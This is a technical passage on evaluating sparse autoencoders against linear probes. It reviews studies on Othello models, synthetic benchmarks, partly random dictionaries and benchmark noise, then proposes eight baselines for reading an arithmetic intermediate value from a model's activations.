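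Coverage is far below reconstruction, probably because many latents respond to a piece only as part of a larger configuration. These latents are precise, but each misses most boards with that piece. The same would happen in the single-digit problem b = d1 + d2 if an SAE had one latent for each pair of digits. Six ordered pairs add up to 5. If they are equally common, the latent for 3 + 2 has a precision of 1 for b = 5 but a recall of 1/6, so its F1 is 0.29. Reconstruction would still be perfect, because one of the six latents is on whenever b is 5. Yet these latents only identify the operands, and the network need not have added them. High coverage is therefore better evidence for an intermediate value than high reconstruction.

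SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the usual measures, sparsity and how well the model predicted moves from the reconstructed activations, but the larger SAEs scored higher on both of these property-based measures. Researchers choose the list of properties, so a latent for anything not on the list doesn't raise the score.

### Othello layer by layer

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained linear probes and SAEs at every layer of their own eight-layer Othello model. Probe accuracy rose with depth. They conclude that SAEs find more distinctive features, while linear probes mainly find features that help classification.

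They base this on maps of the board that measure different things for the two methods. For the SAEs, they counted how often each square appeared among the 50 best latents with an AUROC above 0.7, over ten random seeds. For the probes, they counted the MLP neurons whose weights had a cosine above 0.2 with the probe's direction. The SAE maps have clearer patterns, such as corners and edges in the first layer, but this doesn't show that SAEs recover the board state better. A comparison would need the same score for both methods, as in the study by Karvonen and colleagues.

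Du and colleagues also looked for latents that track whether a disc is *stable*, meaning that no later move can flip it. Latents with an AUROC above 0.8 were most common in layers 2 to 4, and the best score in layer 2 was 0.95. But their labelling rule ignores colour and depends only on which squares are occupied. It marks occupied corners as stable, then occupied edge squares next to a stable square, then interior squares surrounded by stable ones. In the real game, a player can still flip an opposing disc next to their own corner. The two highest scores in layer 2 were both for corners. For a corner, the label just means that the square is occupied, which is a linear function of the moves. A probe on the list of moves would have shown how little of this result requires the network. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may detect corners and edges instead of stability, and that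 their results varied between seeds.

### Artificial activations with 16,384 features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates the activations directly. Each one is a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of about 34 active features out of 16,384, plus a constant. Every feature has its own direction, which is the condition SAEs were designed for. Some features occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and others never occur together.

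Five SAE designs were trained with 4,096 latents each, fewer than the number of features, as is probably also true of SAEs for real language models. Each latent was matched to the feature with the closest direction and scored on how well it detected that feature. The best design was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested groups of latents so that the smallest group must reconstruct the activations by itself. Its mean F1 peaked at about 0.88, while logistic regression probes on the activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features.

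Part of this gap may come from the scoring. Each probe used labels and had its threshold tuned to maximise F1, whereas a latent counted as on whenever its strength was above zero. The two averages may also cover different features. Tuning a threshold for each latent on the same labels would show how much of the gap remains.

The probes' average accuracy was 99.98%, but always answering "off" would be right more than 99% of the time.

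The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations best, but its latents were poor detectors. It picks latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its F1 fell. They suggest that the SAE exploits accidental overlaps between features.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

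Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar gap with 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all from the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

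For real activations, where the true features are unknown, they compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that keep some parts random. An SAE has an *encoder*, which computes the strength of each latent, and a *decoder*, which contains the dictionary's directions. Their three baselines restrict one or the other:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts with random directions, but each may move as long as its cosine with its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder learns freely.
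- The Frozen Encoder computes strengths from fixed random vectors. Training sets only the threshold of each latent and the decoder.

Korznikov and colleagues report that these baselines match trained SAEs. The baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72, and 0.72 for trained SAEs. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a short description of it. The probing and editing figures come from different baselines. All three comparisons use one SAE design with 73,728 latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

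| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The causal editing test copies latent strengths from one city's name to another. After an edit from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder is therefore only slightly better than no edit. Of the baselines, only the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE.

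But the Soft-Frozen Decoder is not fully random. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction learned in training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction almost never has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but a latent can help to detect a feature without matching it that closely. This freedom to move explains at most part of the result, because causal editing still scored 0.681 when they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only 0.31 with a new direction.

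The Frozen Encoder is the most relevant baseline for reading an intermediate value, because a probe uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. With one latent it scored 0.638, where chance is 0.5, so its margin over chance was more than 60% of the trained SAE's.

A random latent can do this well because there are so many to choose from. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the best random latent can be a better detector than that cosine suggests. Testing on new examples doesn't remove the advantage, because the chosen latent still overlaps with the given direction.

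Across layers, models and designs, the fully trained SAEs were still significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing, so "match" is too strong a description. The results do support the narrower claim that a good score on these tests isn't enough to show that training found meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests and not of SAEs in general.

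### How large a difference has to be

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two single runs must differ by about 3.93s to be distinguishable at the 5% level. For probing with one latent, the required difference is 0.035. The Frozen Decoder and the trained SAE in the table differ by 0.029 on the same kind of test, so single runs could not reliably distinguish them. The required difference is only 0.004 in a version of the test that uses the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

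Chanin also checked the tests on 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. One-latent probing scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the quality of an SAE's directions when the labels were common features that the SAE had room for. For features too rare for the SAE to learn, the correlation was 0.01, as it should be. Probes using 16 latents identified the common features with over 99% accuracy on nearly every SAE, although the SAEs' directions differed considerably in quality. A test with many latents and an easy label may therefore fail to rank SAEs.

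Two other tests did worse. Spurious correlation removal deletes the latents linked to a misleading cue and measures how much less a biased probe relies on that cue. On this test, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents most important to one class and checks whether probes for other classes still work. At the usual setting, its score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the quality of the directions, and at larger settings the score fell as training progressed. Chanin recommends against using either test.

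Similar SAEs are hard to rank even with better tests. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and on several tests a different variant scored best with each seed.

### New combinations of familiar features

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, report that linear probes and SAEs both fail when familiar features occur in new combinations. A made-up example with three features in two dimensions shows how this can happen to a probe. Let the features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and call them A, B and C. In training, A occurs with B, giving the state (1, 1), and B occurs with C, giving (−1, 0). A probe for A puts its boundary halfway between these points, with the score

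2x + y − 0.5.

If A occurs with C, the state is (0, −1) and the score is −1.5, so the probe wrongly classifies A as absent. The rule x > −0.5 would get all three cases right, but the training data gives no reason to prefer it.

When there are many more features than dimensions, there may be no linear rule that works for every combination of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million features, 100 of them active at once, methods that exploit sparsity need about 920 dimensions, while linear methods need about 20,000. They set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so these figures indicate only the rough scale.

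An SAE isn't limited to linear rules, but its encoder learns from the combinations in its training data. The alternative is to solve for the strengths f separately for each activation h,

minimise ½‖h − Vf‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where the columns of V are the dictionary's directions. With the true dictionary, this recovered the features almost perfectly in new combinations. With the SAE's dictionary, it didn't close the gap. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore locate the main problem in the directions that SAEs learn, which were often badly wrong. On real activations from Pythia-70M, the separate solution with a learned dictionary beat a probe on the raw activations, so the idea may have practical value.

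In arithmetic, a held-out operand pair is a new combination of familiar numbers. Putting all examples of the same pair in the same data split therefore tests probes and SAEs for this failure.

### Eight baselines for b

The list below applies to the larger problem "a = 150 − b, b = 27 + 16", where the target is the last digit of b and the probe reads the last token of d2. The first six baselines can be run before training an SAE.

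| | Baseline | What to run for b | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Majority rate | Always guess the most common last digit (10% before filtering) | Mistaking uneven classes for a readable value |
| 2 | Input-only probe | Train on one-hot codes of d1 and d2 (10% before filtering) | Crediting the network with what copies of the inputs explain |
| 3 | Untrained network | Train the same probe on several networks with random weights | Crediting training with an effect of the architecture |
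| 4 | Dense linear probe | Use all dimensions, and choose the penalty and layer on validation data | Beating a probe that was needlessly weak |
| 5 | Same token pooling | Give the dense probe and the SAE probe the same tokens, with learned weights if they use several | Mistaking access to more text for better features |
| 6 | Random labels | Shuffle digits among operand pairs; if pairs recur in the test set, also give each pair a fixed random digit | Leaks between training and test data, and memorised sums |
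| 7 | k random latents | Replace the chosen latents with k others that are active about as often | Crediting particular latents when any k would do |
| 8 | Random dictionary | Repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of latents, with a Frozen Encoder | Crediting training with a match found by searching thousands of latents |

The first two baselines show whether the target is worth testing. The last digit is a better target than the whole sum or a carry, for which the copy ceiling is 100%. The researcher should rerun both baselines after filtering.

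An SAE probe needs a stricter version of the second baseline. A linear probe can't compute the last digit from separate copies of the operands, but an SAE's encoder isn't linear. If the state contains only separate codes for d1 = 27 and d2 = 16, a latent can add the two and turn on only when both are present. A linear probe on many such latents can then store the last digit for each pair, even though the network hasn't combined the operands. To detect this, the researcher can train the same SAE on artificial states that contain only copies of the inputs, and can also hold out operand pairs.

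The dense probe's accuracy limits how much an SAE probe could improve on it. If the dense probe predicts the last digit of new pairs with 95% accuracy, an SAE probe can gain at most 5 points. If it reaches 30% and is still improving with more data, generating more problems takes less work than training an SAE. An SAE is more worth trying if the dense probe has stopped improving at a low score and a different penalty or layer doesn't help.

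The last two baselines differ in how they choose latents. Picking latents at random from the trained SAE tests whether the choice matters at all. Latents from the random dictionary come from the same search over thousands of candidates as the trained SAE's, so this baseline is usually harder to beat. Both baselines need several random seeds, and the trained SAE should beat them by more than the variation between seeds.

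### Results that would justify an SAE

An SAE is worth training for b only if it offers something the dense probe doesn't, such as higher accuracy on new operand pairs or equal accuracy from far fewer labelled problems. Both methods would need the same labels and tokens, and the random dictionary would have to score clearly lower than the SAE.

Ten latents that each respond to one last digit of b, whatever the operands, would be a more interesting result. Their coverage would be close to 1, which latents for single operand pairs could not achieve. Because the SAE was trained without labels, they would suggest that the network itself represents the last digit of b. They should also still match that digit when the plus sign becomes a minus. The researcher can test whether the model uses these latents by turning off the one for 3 in the problem above, where b is 43, and turning on the one for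 4. If it does, the last digit of the answer should change from 7 to 6.

An SAE could also reveal an unlabelled quantity. For example, a latent might respond whenever b is close to 50, which could mean that the network estimates the size of the sum separately from its last digit. The researcher could then add this quantity to the program's labels, train a linear probe for it on new problems and run the first six baselines again.
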